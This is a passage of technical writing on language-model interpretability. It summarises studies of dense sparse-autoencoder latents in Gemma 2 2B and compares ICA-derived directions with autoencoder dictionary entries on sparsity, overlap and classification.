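Some features, such as a token's position in a sentence, may be relevant to every token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied entries that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. To test whether these were a by-product of training, they removed the directions of the dense entries from a layer of Gemma 2 2B. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense entries. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary entries did not have this effect.

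If training always produced some dense entries, new ones should have appeared in other directions, so the result suggests that the density comes from a particular part of the residual stream. Sun and colleagues also looked at what activates the entries and how they affect the model, because this result doesn't show what that part represents.

Many dense entries come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Since an entry's activity can't be negative, the autoencoder needs two entries to represent one axis with both positive and negative values. If a signal is rarely zero and is positive half the time, each entry in the pair is active on about half the tokens. A bilinear entry can represent both directions but doesn't indicate which one is active.

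Sun and colleagues sorted the dense entries into several types. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others promote words that share a first letter. One of these is active on 16 per cent of tokens and mainly affects words beginning with R. Another group seems to follow the current topic, whatever that topic is. When the researchers strengthened one of these entries, the model's continuation usually matched what the entry had responded to earlier in the same text. When they compared the continuation with examples from other texts, the match was unclear in 53 to 80 per cent of cases. Someone who reads an entry's top examples from many texts could therefore miss its function.

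Another group of entries lies in directions that hardly affect the next-token scores directly. Removing one pair of these entries still made the model's predictions more certain, but much less so when the researchers held the RMSNorm divisor fixed. The pair therefore works partly like the large coordinates that Qiu and colleagues studied, which rescale the others.

### Comparing ICA axes with dictionary entries

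Liu and Han's *ICA Lens* finds directions without training a dictionary. They applied it to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, after dividing each vector by its length. When the algorithm didn't converge, they accepted the result if 95 per cent of the axes were stable. Otherwise, they halved the number of axes and tried again. A second expert checked the 127 labels that the annotators were confident about and found 121 supported and six partly supported. On one axis, labelled "after", that word scored 22.7 (ignoring the sign) in "The puppy ran after the ball", and "through" scored 1.5 in the same position.

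TopK gives a sparse code to any data, so an autoencoder's sparse code isn't evidence that the data themselves are sparse. Heavy tails along ICA axes are better evidence, because no rotation can produce them in data that follow a bell curve in every direction. In all three models, the ICA axes had far higher kurtosis than random directions, and the decoder directions of public sparse autoencoders fell in between. Liu and Han measured the decoder directions with plain dot products, without the encoder or its sparsity rule, so the heavy tails come from the model's vectors.

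They compared these directions with random ones in the same trained models, not with ICA axes from random-weight models, so some of the heavy tails may reflect only which word is present. Their own measurements make this more likely. When they shortened the text before each token, the axes with the highest kurtosis tended to need the least context (correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). The sparsest axes therefore often resemble the single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in random models.

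ICA axes and dictionary entries overlap only partly. The "after" axis had a cosine of 0.44 with the closest entry in a public autoencoder, and that entry was the most active one on the axis's top example. For an axis about water, the closest entry had a cosine of only 0.10 and was inactive on the axis's top example. ICA axes also tended to stay active over longer stretches of text. In a sentence about visiting a bank, a finance axis stayed active through "deposit", "check" and "cash", while autoencoder entries mostly responded to single words.

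In classification with a few selected features, ICA was competitive with the public autoencoders and better than principal components. ICA has at most one axis per coordinate, so chance matches are less likely than in a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries. In another test, Liu and Han removed the features most associated with one topic and measured the effect on classifiers for that topic and others. ICA was more selective when they removed a small or moderate number of features. The autoencoders matched or beat it when many features were removed, because the same number of features is a much larger share of ICA's axes.
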